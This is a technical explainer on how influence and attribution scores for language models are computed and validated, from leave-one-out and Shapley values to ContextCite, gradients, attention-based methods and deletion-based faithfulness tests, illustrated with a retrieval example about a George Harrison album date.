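# Validating Attribution-Based Influence Scores in Language Tasks

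## What an influence score says and what a task needs from it

An influence score estimates how much a piece of text, or an internal part of a language model, affected something the model wrote. Researchers often compute these scores by removing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. Developers use them to pick the document an answer should cite, flag answers the model may have invented, shorten long inputs, find the message that triggered an agent's action, divide up a reward during training, and choose which part of a model to edit. Scholars use them to argue about which words in a text produce its effect. Each use needs its own evidence that the score measures what the task requires.

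### One date, two claims

Suppose someone asks an assistant when George Harrison's first solo album came out. The assistant fetches a few Wikipedia passages and reads them along with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. It answers "November 1968" and cites a paragraph about Harrison. The paragraph gives November 1968 as the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, so the citation looks sound.

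*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses this paragraph to illustrate a test of support. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", as the reader would here. The test also covers statements that take a step of reasoning. For example, the paragraph puts Harrison's birth in February 1943, so according to it he was 25 when the album appeared. The test doesn't involve the assistant, so one could also apply it to a sentence in a newspaper. A statement can pass the test even if the passage is false.

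The date may still have come from somewhere else. A model trained on many texts about the Beatles might write "November 1968" without using the passages, then cite whichever paragraph agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They point out that a model that says Berlin is the capital of Germany will cite the same document whether it took the fact from that document or learned it in training. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

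One way to tell the cases apart is to change the date. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replace a value such as 1968 throughout the retrieved passages, titles included, with a false one, say 1971, and put the question again. An assistant that now answers 1971 took the date from the passages. One that still answers 1968 took it from memory, even if it cites a paragraph that now reads 1971. (Some answers fit neither pattern, for instance when the model reports both dates and objects that the source looks wrong.)

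A reader who only wants the right date, and can read the paragraph, needs to know only that the paragraph supports the answer. Whether the answer came from the paragraph matters more where the documents are hard to check, as in law or medicine, or where someone later corrects the passage and expects the assistant's answer to change with it. The answer's origin also affects how much evidence it adds. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model corroborates the information a user supplied if it would have given the same answer anyway, but adds no evidence if it is only repeating that information. On that view, an answer from memory that agrees with the passage can be worth more than one copied from it, provided the reader knows which one she has. The corroboration is only partly independent if the model learned the date from the same Wikipedia article.

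Passages that a model doesn't cite can also influence its output. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality, citing exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. When the experimenters removed documents one at a time, removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents shifted the answer or the set of citations. Perhaps the passages about other American filmmakers made the answer more stable, though the experiment does not establish that.

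### The vocabulary of influence

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is tiny for a long response, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, or log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose the model gives "1968" a probability of 0.9 with the Harrison paragraph present and 0.3 without it. The natural logarithms are −0.11 and −1.20, so removing the paragraph lowers the log-probability by about 1.1, which means the date becomes a third as likely.

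A source is a unit of input that receives a score. The analyst chooses whether it is a token, a sentence or a whole passage. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for scoring the text in a model's context, mostly uses sentences. Ablation means removing or masking a source and measuring what changes. Analysts can also ablate parts of the model itself by switching off a component such as a layer or a single neuron.

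Ablating the paragraph shows what the model would have done without it. Changing the paragraph's date from 1968 to 1971 tests a different counterfactual, and the two results may disagree. Without the paragraph, the model can answer from memory with nothing in the input to contradict it, whereas a false date forces the answer to follow either the paragraph or memory.

After changing the input, an evaluator can either rescore the original output, by computing its probability under the new input, or regenerate, by letting the model write a new output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) gives an example that shows why this choice matters, although it involves removing a training document rather than changing the input. A model gives the diameter of the Moon as "3,475 kilometers". If the removal leads it to write "3,475,000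 meters" instead, the original wording may have become much less likely even though the claim is the same.

Zhou and colleagues define influence by regenerating answers. They record the model's answer with a piece of information present, then sample four answers without it. The information counts as influential if the first answer matches it and at most one of the four does. It counts as non-influential if the first answer doesn't match it, or if three or four of the others do. They leave the case unscored if the first answer and exactly two of the four match. By this definition, a hint has no influence if it only raises the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway, though a score based on log-probability could well count that hint as influential.

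### Support, cause and persuasion

Worledge and colleagues call the two kinds of claim in the Harrison case corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support a statement, whether or not the model used them. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce it. If a different model wrote the same sentence, the contributing sources might change, but the corroborating ones would not. They used the contributive term only for training documents, where the comparison is with a model that never trained on the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to the input text, where the comparison requires only another pass through the same model, without retraining.

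The distinction between corroborative and contributive methods is most useful when a model misreads something. If the model misreads a passage and writes a false sentence, a corroborative method may return nothing, since nothing in the input supports the sentence. A contributive method should return the misread passage, which someone correcting the error would want to see. The two methods can also be used in sequence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues first find the sentences that led to a statement, then ask the model whether those sentences support it. They reason that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sentences that led to it do not support it.

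*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. For influence scores, faithfulness is how closely the scores match the model's actual dependence on the items being scored. A heat map that highlights "November 1968" in the Harrison paragraph looks right whether or not the model read the date there, while a faithful map might highlight a stray heading and look absurd.

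They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. People who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation, and labels that mark the "important" words record what a model ought to use rather than what it does use. They worry most about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation that does not match how the model reached it. Because any explanation simplifies, a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails, so they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

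The word "faithful" is misleading because writers on retrieval-augmented generation often use it to mean that the cited document supports the answer, which is corroboration.

### Three questions about any score

Whether someone can rely on an influence score for a given purpose depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Does the score predict what an intervention does to the model?
2. Is that effect the quantity the task needs?
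3. Does the task's result, or the conclusion someone draws from it, depend on the score?

A score can fail to predict the effects of interventions for mundane reasons. For example, a tool that rates passages by how closely their wording resembles the answer might give its top rating to an album review that mentions Harrison and 1968 in passing, and a low one to the biographical paragraph. Deleting each passage in turn would reveal the fault, because the model answers as confidently as before without the review but no longer gives the date without the biographical paragraph.

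Other scores correctly predict the effect of a deletion but still measure the wrong quantity for the task. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries. Its example is a documentation page for pandas, a Python library for handling tables, which correctly states that a certain command works in version 1. If the model already has this fact in its weights, removing the page changes little, and the page scores near zero. That score accurately predicts the effect of the deletion, but a programmer who wants to verify the answer needs the page, and a system that discards low-scoring text would throw it away. A low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows what it says. Trinh and colleagues add that the usual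 tests of attribution methods cannot expose this problem, because they also work by removing text.

The Harrison citation raises a related difficulty. Abbas and colleagues argue that removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate date at once. The resulting fall in probability measures how much the passage contributed to the likelihood of "1968", which is different from identifying where the date came from.

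Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example of a result that does not depend on the scores at all. A system shows users a heat-map that highlights random content words in the input text when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the maps that look sensible, and their decisions improve. The improvement is real, and a study of those users would report a success, but the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They only signal whether the output is correct, which a green or red light could do as well.

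The remedy is to replace the real scores with control scores (random, shuffled or uniform) and check whether the result still holds. Zhou and colleagues apply the same logic to training. They train one model to state whether an answer relied on supplied information, and a comparison model on the same examples with each statement taken from another example at random. Because the format is the same and only the correctness of the labels differs, the comparison separates learning what influenced an answer from learning to write a sentence about influence.

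A good answer to one question is little evidence about the others. The invented heat-map helps its users even though it predicts nothing about the model. Conversely, a developer might have scores that correctly predict the effect of every deletion, use them to shorten the model's input, and get better answers only because shorter inputs are easier for the model, in which case deleting sentences at random would have worked just as well.

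### What different uses ask for

Worledge and colleagues similarly matched uses to requirements. Someone checking an answer needs a few good supporting documents, while a scheme that pays authors for their contributions must find every contributor and produce the same result when rerun. The uses of influence scores differ at least as much in what they require.

| Use | What it takes from the score | Criterion it imposes |
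|---|---|---|
| Citing sources | The passage behind a statement | The passage supports the statement, and changing its content changes the statement |
| Detecting hallucinations | How far an answer depends on the supplied text | The score separates wrong or unsupported answers from good ones, and adds to simpler signals such as the model's confidence |
| Pruning context | A ranking of sources to keep or drop | Answers from the shortened input hold up, and beat those from equally short inputs chosen without the score |
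| Tracing reasoning and agent actions | The earlier step, message or tool result behind an action | Altering that step and letting the model continue changes the action |
| Dividing a reward | Each token's share of the reward | Training with these shares beats training with uniform or shuffled ones |
| Editing or steering a model | The component to change | A change there alters the target behaviour, spares the rest, and works better than a change elsewhere |
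| Analysing texts | The words or concepts behind a model's output | The conclusion holds for the texts themselves, and does not survive when control scores replace the real ones |

Some of these criteria do not require a faithful score. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, prune the less important parts of a context and judge the result by answer quality. A search engine's relevance ranking could in principle pass the same test, even though it does not measure the answering model.

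Hallucination detection is a harder task for influence scores, because even perfect knowledge of influence would miss some errors. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) treats contributive attribution as identifying whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory. Mismatches between the two made errors more likely, but correct attribution did not guarantee a correct answer. For example, a model can copy a wrong date from the context.

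The gap between score and conclusion is even wider in text analysis, where researchers use a score for one model's dependence on a word to draw conclusions about the texts or the people who wrote them. Another model could sort the same texts equally well while relying on different words.

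## How influence on an output is computed

In most methods for scoring text, the analyst splits the context into d sources and asks how probable the model's original response would be with only some of them present. An ablation vector v has a 1 for each source that is kept and a 0 for each that is removed, and f(v) is the probability of the original response with only the kept sources present. Ten sources already allow 1,024 different vectors, so the methods differ mainly in which vectors they try, or in what they use instead of trying any.

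### Removing one source at a time

Leave-one-out tries the full context and then the d contexts that lack a single source. For a response R, a query Q and a context C, source i receives the score

scoreᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without source i)

A positive score means the response becomes less likely without the source, and a negative score means it becomes more likely. Each probability takes one forward pass, a single run of the network over existing text, so the whole calculation takes d + 1 passes. This takes little computation for five retrieved passages but much more for long documents scored by sentence. The articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues sampled from TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872.

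*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce this computation. One of them, key-value caching, leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal calculations for the first forty sentences do not depend on the forty-first, and the program can reuse them after removing that sentence. In theory this saves about half the work, but the measured speed was about 1.6 times the original.

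The other shortcuts are approximations. Hierarchical attribution removes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from that shortened context. Proxy modelling gives the large model's response to a smaller model from the same family and measures how the smaller model's probabilities change. The small model can also discard most of the sources before the large model rescores the rest.

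Liu and colleagues tested the assumptions behind these shortcuts on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Combining the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that scoring a response took about a thirtieth as long as generating it.

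The evaluation measured how well the approximations agreed with the large model's own leave-one-out scores, so the approximations share any flaws in those scores. A high average correlation could also hide cases where a small model overstates a passage's influence on the large model because the small model needs the passage for a fact that the large model remembers.

### Two passages with the same date

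Suppose passages A and B both state that an album came out in November 1968. The model gives that date a probability of 0.9 if its input includes at least one of the passages, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing A alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so A's leave-one-out score is 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason. Removing both lowers the log-probability by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9, or about 2.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The two individual scores add up to 0, so their sum misses this joint effect.

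Shapley values avoid this mistake. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. The calculation adds the sources in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it arrives. If A arrives first, it contributes 2.20 and B contributes nothing. If B arrives first, the contributions swap. Each passage therefore gets 1.10. In general, with F(S) as the log-probability of the response given the set of sources S,

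φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out source i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The values always add up to the difference between having all the sources and having none, which is 2.20 here.

All of these numbers are correct, but they answer different questions:

| Quantity | Value | Question it answers | Task it suits |
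|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 for each passage | What changes if only this passage goes? | Deciding whether one passage is expendable |
| Removing both | 2.20 for the pair | Does the answer depend on having the date in the input? | Checking whether the answer relies on the supplied text |
| Shapley value | 1.10 for each passage | What is this passage's share of the total? | Dividing credit or payment |
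| One passage compared with none | 2.20 for each passage | Is this passage enough by itself? | Choosing a passage to keep or to consider for a citation |

A system that shortens its input by deleting every source with a leave-one-out score of 0 would delete both passages and lose the answer. To keep the answer, it would have to delete one passage and then recompute the other's score, which would be 2.20.

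Basing payments on Shapley values also has a drawback, because an owner can increase their share by submitting duplicates. If the owner of B submits the same passage twice, the three interchangeable passages each get a value of about 0.73, and that owner's share rises from a half to two thirds.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation for the 42 sentences of an average HotpotQA context would need about 4.4 trillion probabilities. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for retrieved documents, and notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of them. Analysts with more sources can average over a random sample of the orders in which sources are added, or work from coarse units to fine ones, as *TextGenSHAP* (2023) did for contexts thousands of tokens long. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting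 the sources behind a search engine's generated answer, uses a language model for scoring and measures quality against the full Shapley calculation.

*Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) applies the same logic to retrievers, the programs that fetch passages. It uses Shapley values to divide credit among them and interprets a near-zero marginal contribution as a sign that a retriever is redundant given the others.

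Real documents often repeat facts, for example in a chart and in the text. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for such repetition in long reports, filings and papers. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had a second copy of a required fact outside the location the benchmark lists as evidence. A language model identified these copies, but human reviewers found some it had missed, and correcting for those raises the estimate to roughly a third.

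They then covered the listed location with a grey box and asked the question again. When the input contained another copy of the fact, 76 to 94 per cent of correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every copy they had annotated, only 20 to 53 per cent did. A test that masks one location would therefore have missed the dependence on the fact for 41 to 56 per cent of the correct answers. The gap is large for every model, but the figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model on a selected set of questions, and two of the four models failed a validity check set in advance.

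Masking all the copies requires finding them first. An automatic search closed 78 per cent of the gap between masking one location and masking every annotated copy. Yuan and colleagues point out that even then, no combination of masks on A and B can show which of the two the model used.

### Fitting a formula to random ablations

ContextCite tries a small number of random ablation vectors and fits a simple formula, called a surrogate model, to the results:

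1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random vector that keeps each source with probability one half, and compute f(v), the probability of the original response under it.
3. Convert that probability to log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), also known as the logit. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear formula better.
4. Repeat this for a few dozen vectors, then fit logit f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d. The fitting uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero.
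5. Take each weight wᵢ as the score of source i.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 vectors could be enough even for contexts with many more than 32 sentences. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica with 98 sentences of context, only two sentences mattered much, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each. If only k of the d sources matter, the number of vectors needed should in theory grow in proportion to k log d, and so only slowly with d. The researchers estimated that using 32 vectors takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response, though the passes can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the response.

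LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifiers, also fits a linear formula to random ablations, but it gives more weight to ablations that change the input only a little. Kernel SHAP chooses the weights so that the fitted formula yields Shapley values. ContextCite weights all ablations equally. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, ContextCite picked out sources whose removal had a larger effect, especially with few ablations. That comparison measured how well each method finds influential sources, so it isn't a reason to prefer ContextCite for dividing a payment.

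A linear formula cannot fully capture the redundancy between passages A and B. Fitted without the LASSO penalty to all four combinations of the two, the formula gives each passage a weight of 2.20 in log-odds. It predicts a probability of 0.96 with both passages, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, whereas the true values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The scores correctly show that both passages matter, which leave-one-out misses, but they wrongly imply that removing only one would lower the probability.

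Yuan and colleagues saw the same splitting of credit when they ran ContextCite with 128 ablations. The block of text listed as evidence for a fact scored about a third as high when the fact was repeated elsewhere as when it was not. All the copies together scored about as high as a single block without copies. The listed block's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13, so a user who looked only at the top few sources could easily miss it.

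The number of sources removed at once determines whether the analyst can detect redundancy. If each source has an even chance of being removed, a quarter of ablations remove both of two copies, but only one in 32 removes all of five copies. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) proposes C-LIME, a variant of LIME that removes only a few units at a time to keep the altered inputs close to the original, and uses perhaps five or ten ablations per unit. However, an ablation that removes two of a hundred sentences at random has only a one in 4,950 chance of removing two particular copies.

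Cohen-Wang and colleagues list several limits of ContextCite. They suspected that the linear formula would fail when many sources contain the same information, and they advise users to hold out a few ablations and check whether the formula predicts their results. Deleting one sentence can also change the meaning of another. Their example is "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. They also note that a passage can get a low score if the model had already learned its content, as with the pandas page. Leave-one-out and Shapley values based on deletion have the same problem.

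### Gradients

Gradient methods measure influence using derivatives instead of ablation. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. One backward pass, which runs the network's calculation in reverse, gives the derivative of the response's log-probability with respect to each of these numbers. A common score for a source is the sum of the absolute values of these derivatives over its tokens. One backward pass is enough to score any number of sources, but it takes more time and memory than a forward pass and requires access to the model's internals.

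The result describes the effect of a tiny change to the embeddings, but deleting a sentence is a much larger change. If the model is nearly certain of its answer, small changes may barely affect the log-probability, even though removing the passage would sharply lower it. Absolute values also discard the sign, so a source that made the answer less likely can score as highly as one that supported it.

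Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, addresses the problem of near-certainty by adding up gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for an absence of information, to the actual input x. Each number xᵢ in the input gets the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the log-probability of the response and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A program approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. If the model treats A and B alike, and the baseline behaves like an input with neither passage, each receives 1.10, as with Shapley values.

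The problem is that the scores change with the baseline, which might be zeros, an average embedding or a neutral piece of text. A further problem for text is that most points on the line between two embeddings do not correspond to any word, so the method relies on the model's behaviour on inputs it would never encounter. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on a choice like that of the baseline, and that researchers should report it. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

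### Attention weights, averaged and learned

One way to estimate a source's influence on an output is to use the model's attention weights. Each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, contains several attention heads. When the model processes a token, each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. The simplest score averages the weights over all heads and layers, then sums them over the source's tokens. The model already computes the weights, so the score takes little extra computation.

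However, an attention weight shows how much a head draws from a token, and later calculations may not use what it drew. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried average attention as an alternative to ContextCite, it did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini. A user can't tell from the weights alone whether average attention will work well on her model.

One reason is that heads have different functions. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model answering a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head in layer 19 put high weight on "27", "21" and "25", the distances in the answer, while heads in other layers attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging across heads mixes the useful head's weights with those of the others.

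Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of source i is

scoreᵢ = Σ θ_h × (attention from head h to source i)

where the sum runs over all the heads in all the layers, and the attention is an average over the tokens of the response. To find the coefficients θ, they took 2,000 training examples, performed 32 random ablations on each, and chose the coefficients whose predictions correlated best with the log-odds of the response under those ablations. That costs about 64,000 forward passes. Afterwards, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Compared with ContextCite's 32 passes per response, the training pays for itself after roughly 2,000 responses, as long as the developer keeps the same model, because the coefficients belong to one model's heads.

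AT2 performed as well as surrogate models fitted separately to each example with many ablations, even on a Phi model where average attention performed poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Since AT2 learns to imitate the effects of ablation, there is no reason to expect it to avoid ablation's limits.

### Deleting or replacing

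All of these methods need a way to simulate a source's absence. ContextCite deletes the source's words, while AT2's training leaves them in place but blocks every attention head from attending to them. An analyst could also replace the words with a placeholder or other text, as in the previous section's test, which changes 1968 to 1971.

In the two-passage example, deleting A gives a score of 0 because B still supplies the date. Changing the date in A to 1971 makes the two passages contradict each other. If the probability of "1968" then fell to 0.5, the score would be ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. Deletion measures whether the answer needs A, while replacement measures whether changing A can change the answer despite B and the model's memory. Replacement is closer to what someone needs to know if they plan to correct A and hope to change the answer.

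Influence scores also depend on what replaces the removed part of the input. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three standard definitions of absence. The first uses a fixed reference value, the second draws a replacement at random regardless of the rest of the input, and the third draws one that fits what remains. For text, these might be a blank marker, a sentence from an unrelated document and a plausible alternative sentence. Sarpong and Commey note that random and fitting replacements give the same scores only if the parts of the input are independent of one another, and sentences in a passage are not.

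### Rescoring or regenerating

ContextCite can also fail when one sentence of an output follows from an earlier one. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a passage states that a man was born in 1990, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To score the second sentence, ContextCite computes its probability given the context, the question and the first sentence. When it removes the passage, the first sentence remains and the age still follows from it, so the passage gets almost no credit for the age.

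In causal inference terms, this rescoring measures a direct effect, which is what a cause does while the steps in between stay fixed. A total effect also includes what the cause does through those steps, so measuring it requires regenerating the response. Without the passage, the model may write a different birth year or omit it, and the age will change with it. Rescoring the whole response captures the passage's effect on the birth year but still computes the probability of the age with the original birth year in place. The direct effect is the right measure of what the model used as it wrote the second sentence, but the total effect is better for judging whether the passage is responsible for the stated age.

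Rescoring is quick and precise, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Regeneration needs only the model's text, but it takes more computation because the model has to write a new answer for each ablation. If the model samples its words at random, the answer may also change even when the input doesn't. Regeneration also requires a numerical measure of the difference between two texts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare several, including the similarity of the texts' embeddings and a separate model's estimate of how likely one text is to imply the other.

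One example uses the question of where Beyoncé was born. When the relevant phrase is removed from the context, the model replies that the context does not say, and comparing this reply with the original answer gives a score of 0.01. When only part of the phrase is removed, the model writes "She was born in Houston" instead of "She was born and raised in Houston", and the score is 0.4 even though the birthplace is the same. A measure of general similarity can also fail in the opposite direction, by treating two sentences as nearly identical when they differ only in a date. For a task that depends on one fact, it is safer to check whether that fact changed.

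In the experiments, some text-only measures gave scores close to those from log-probabilities. But human judges saw differences in faithfulness between some methods that the automated tests had rated as similar. Those judgements concern how faithful the scores seemed, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

### Choosing the size of a source

The scores also depend on how finely the analyst divides the text. Passages are few and make sense on their own, but a high score for a passage does not show which of its claims mattered. Words are more specific but harder to remove cleanly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite predicted the effects of ablations less accurately with single words as sources than with sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

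Scores for text units of one size cannot always be converted into scores for units of another. If the two statements of the 1968 date are sentences in the same passage, each sentence has a leave-one-out score of 0, while the passage has a score of 2.20. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores in HotpotQA, which suggests that such cases were uncommon there, but the correlation may not hold for a financial report that repeats its main figures.

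Monteiro Paes and colleagues score paragraphs or sentences first, then split only the most important ones into phrases and words, which keeps the number of model runs manageable. This method can miss a fact that appears twice. If both copies are in one paragraph, removing that paragraph reveals its importance. But if they are in different paragraphs and the analyst removes one paragraph at a time, both paragraphs score 0 at the first step and are never split.

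## Testing scores by removing and replacing text

Attribution methods often rank the sources of the same response differently, and the rankings alone do not show which method is right. Researchers usually check a method by changing the text and seeing whether the model's output changes as the scores predict. Most of these tests delete text, and some replace it. The tests also have faults, and on one measure in a recent comparison, random scores beat all but one of the attribution methods.

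### Four measures of faithfulness

ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text models, introduced two measures called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both start from a rationale r, which is the part of the input with the highest scores. As Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, explain, a test of comprehensiveness removes the rationale, and a test of sufficiency keeps the rationale and removes everything else. With R as the response, Q as the query and C as the context,

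comprehensiveness = p(R | Q, C) − p(R | Q, C without r)

sufficiency = p(R | Q, C) − p(R | Q, r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the response needed the rationale. A low sufficiency value means that the rationale was enough by itself, so a good rationale has a low number here. (Some researchers reverse the sign or rescale the measure so that higher is better.)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged ContextCite by two other measures. The top-k log-probability drop is the logarithmic version of comprehensiveness, with the k highest-scoring sources as the rationale:

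top-k drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the top k sources)

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores together. The tester draws m random ablation vectors, adds up the scores of the sources that each vector keeps, and compares these sums with the measured probabilities:

LDS = ρ( [f(v₁), …, f(v_m)], [s·v₁, …, s·v_m] )

Here s·v is the sum of the scores of the kept sources, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists have the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

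Suppose a context has three passages. Passage A states that an album came out in November 1968, B mentions the date in passing, and C describes the sleeve. The model gives the date a probability of 0.9 with both A and B, 0.8 with A but not B, 0.6 with B but not A, and 0.1 with neither. Including C doesn't change these probabilities. Method X gives A a score of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Method Y, which is based on shared wording, gives A 0.3, B 0.1 and C 0.6.

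| Measure | Method X | Method Y | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of the top source | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | Higher |
| Sufficiency of the top source | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | Lower |
| Top-1 log-probability drop | ln(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.41 | 0 | Higher |
| LDS over four ablations | 1 | 0 | Higher |

The four ablations in the last row keep A and B, A and C, B alone, and C alone. The probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Method X's sums are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which are in the same order as the probabilities. Method Y's sums are 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, and their rank correlation with the probabilities is zero. A real test would use many more ablations.

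Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree about the same rationale. If A and B each gave a probability of 0.9 alone, A would score 0 on both measures. An irrelevant passage would also have a comprehensiveness of 0, but a sufficiency of 0 is a perfect score. Both results are correct because A would be sufficient but not necessary.

LDS tests only the order of the predictions, so multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would not change its LDS. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition called agreement, which requires the predicted change to match the measured change to within a stated tolerance. Estimating how far an answer's probability will fall requires agreement, but the order is enough for deciding which passage to read first.

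### Why deletion methods do well on deletion tests

A method's top-1 drop is, by definition, the leave-one-out score of the source it ranks first. Leave-one-out ranks the source with the largest score first, so no method can beat it on this measure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this by calling leave-one-out an oracle for k = 1.

Leave-one-out gets the best possible top-1 drop even when its ranking is misleading. Suppose passages A and B both state the date, and a third passage, D, raises the date's probability from 0.8 to 0.9. Removing D lowers the log-probability by about 0.12, while removing A or B alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out ranks D first. If k is 2, the test removes D and either A or B, and the drop is still 0.12. Removing A and B together would lower the probability to 0.1, a log-probability drop of 2.20.

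ContextCite has a similar advantage on LDS. It fits its formula to the effects of random deletions, and LDS then measures how well the scores predict the effects of other random deletions. This is a reasonable test of whether the formula generalises, which is not guaranteed when a method fits 98 weights to 32 ablations. It is weaker evidence that ContextCite is better than gradients or attention weights at identifying what the model used, because those methods are not fitted to deletions. The same caution applies to AT2, which learns its coefficients from ablations.

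Noiser, the scoring method of Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, is a less obvious case. It adds noise to the embedding of each token in turn and records how far the probability of the output falls. It uses the most noise that can be added to the most sensitive token without changing the model's answer. The researchers evaluated Noiser with a test that randomly blanks out embeddings. Adding noise and blanking are similar enough that a method based on one could have an advantage in a test based on the other.

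One remedy is to compute the scores with one kind of change and test them with another, such as scoring by deleting text and testing by replacing it. A method that does well with both kinds of change is less likely to have succeeded because the test resembled the scoring.

### Text unlike the training data

A test might keep only the highest-scoring fifth of the words in a film review and delete the rest. The remaining text may be "gorgeous seductive", which no longer reads like a review. If the model's prediction changes, the cause could be the loss of the other words or the strangeness of the fragment. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution because they differ from the text the model was trained on.

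Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens. They used Gemma-2b, a small Google model from that year, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They altered 10 to 50 per cent of the words, starting with the highest-scoring, and computed each altered sentence's probability under the model. They counted a sentence as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99 per cent of the originals. The ranges below cover three scoring methods and are for the instruction-tuned version of the model, which had no special training for this task.

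| Treatment of the highest-scoring words | Sentences out-of-distribution |
|---|---|
| Another model writes fluent replacements | 1–11% |
| Delete them | 20–81% |
| Block the model's attention to them | 63–81% |
| Put a placeholder in their place | 93–100% |

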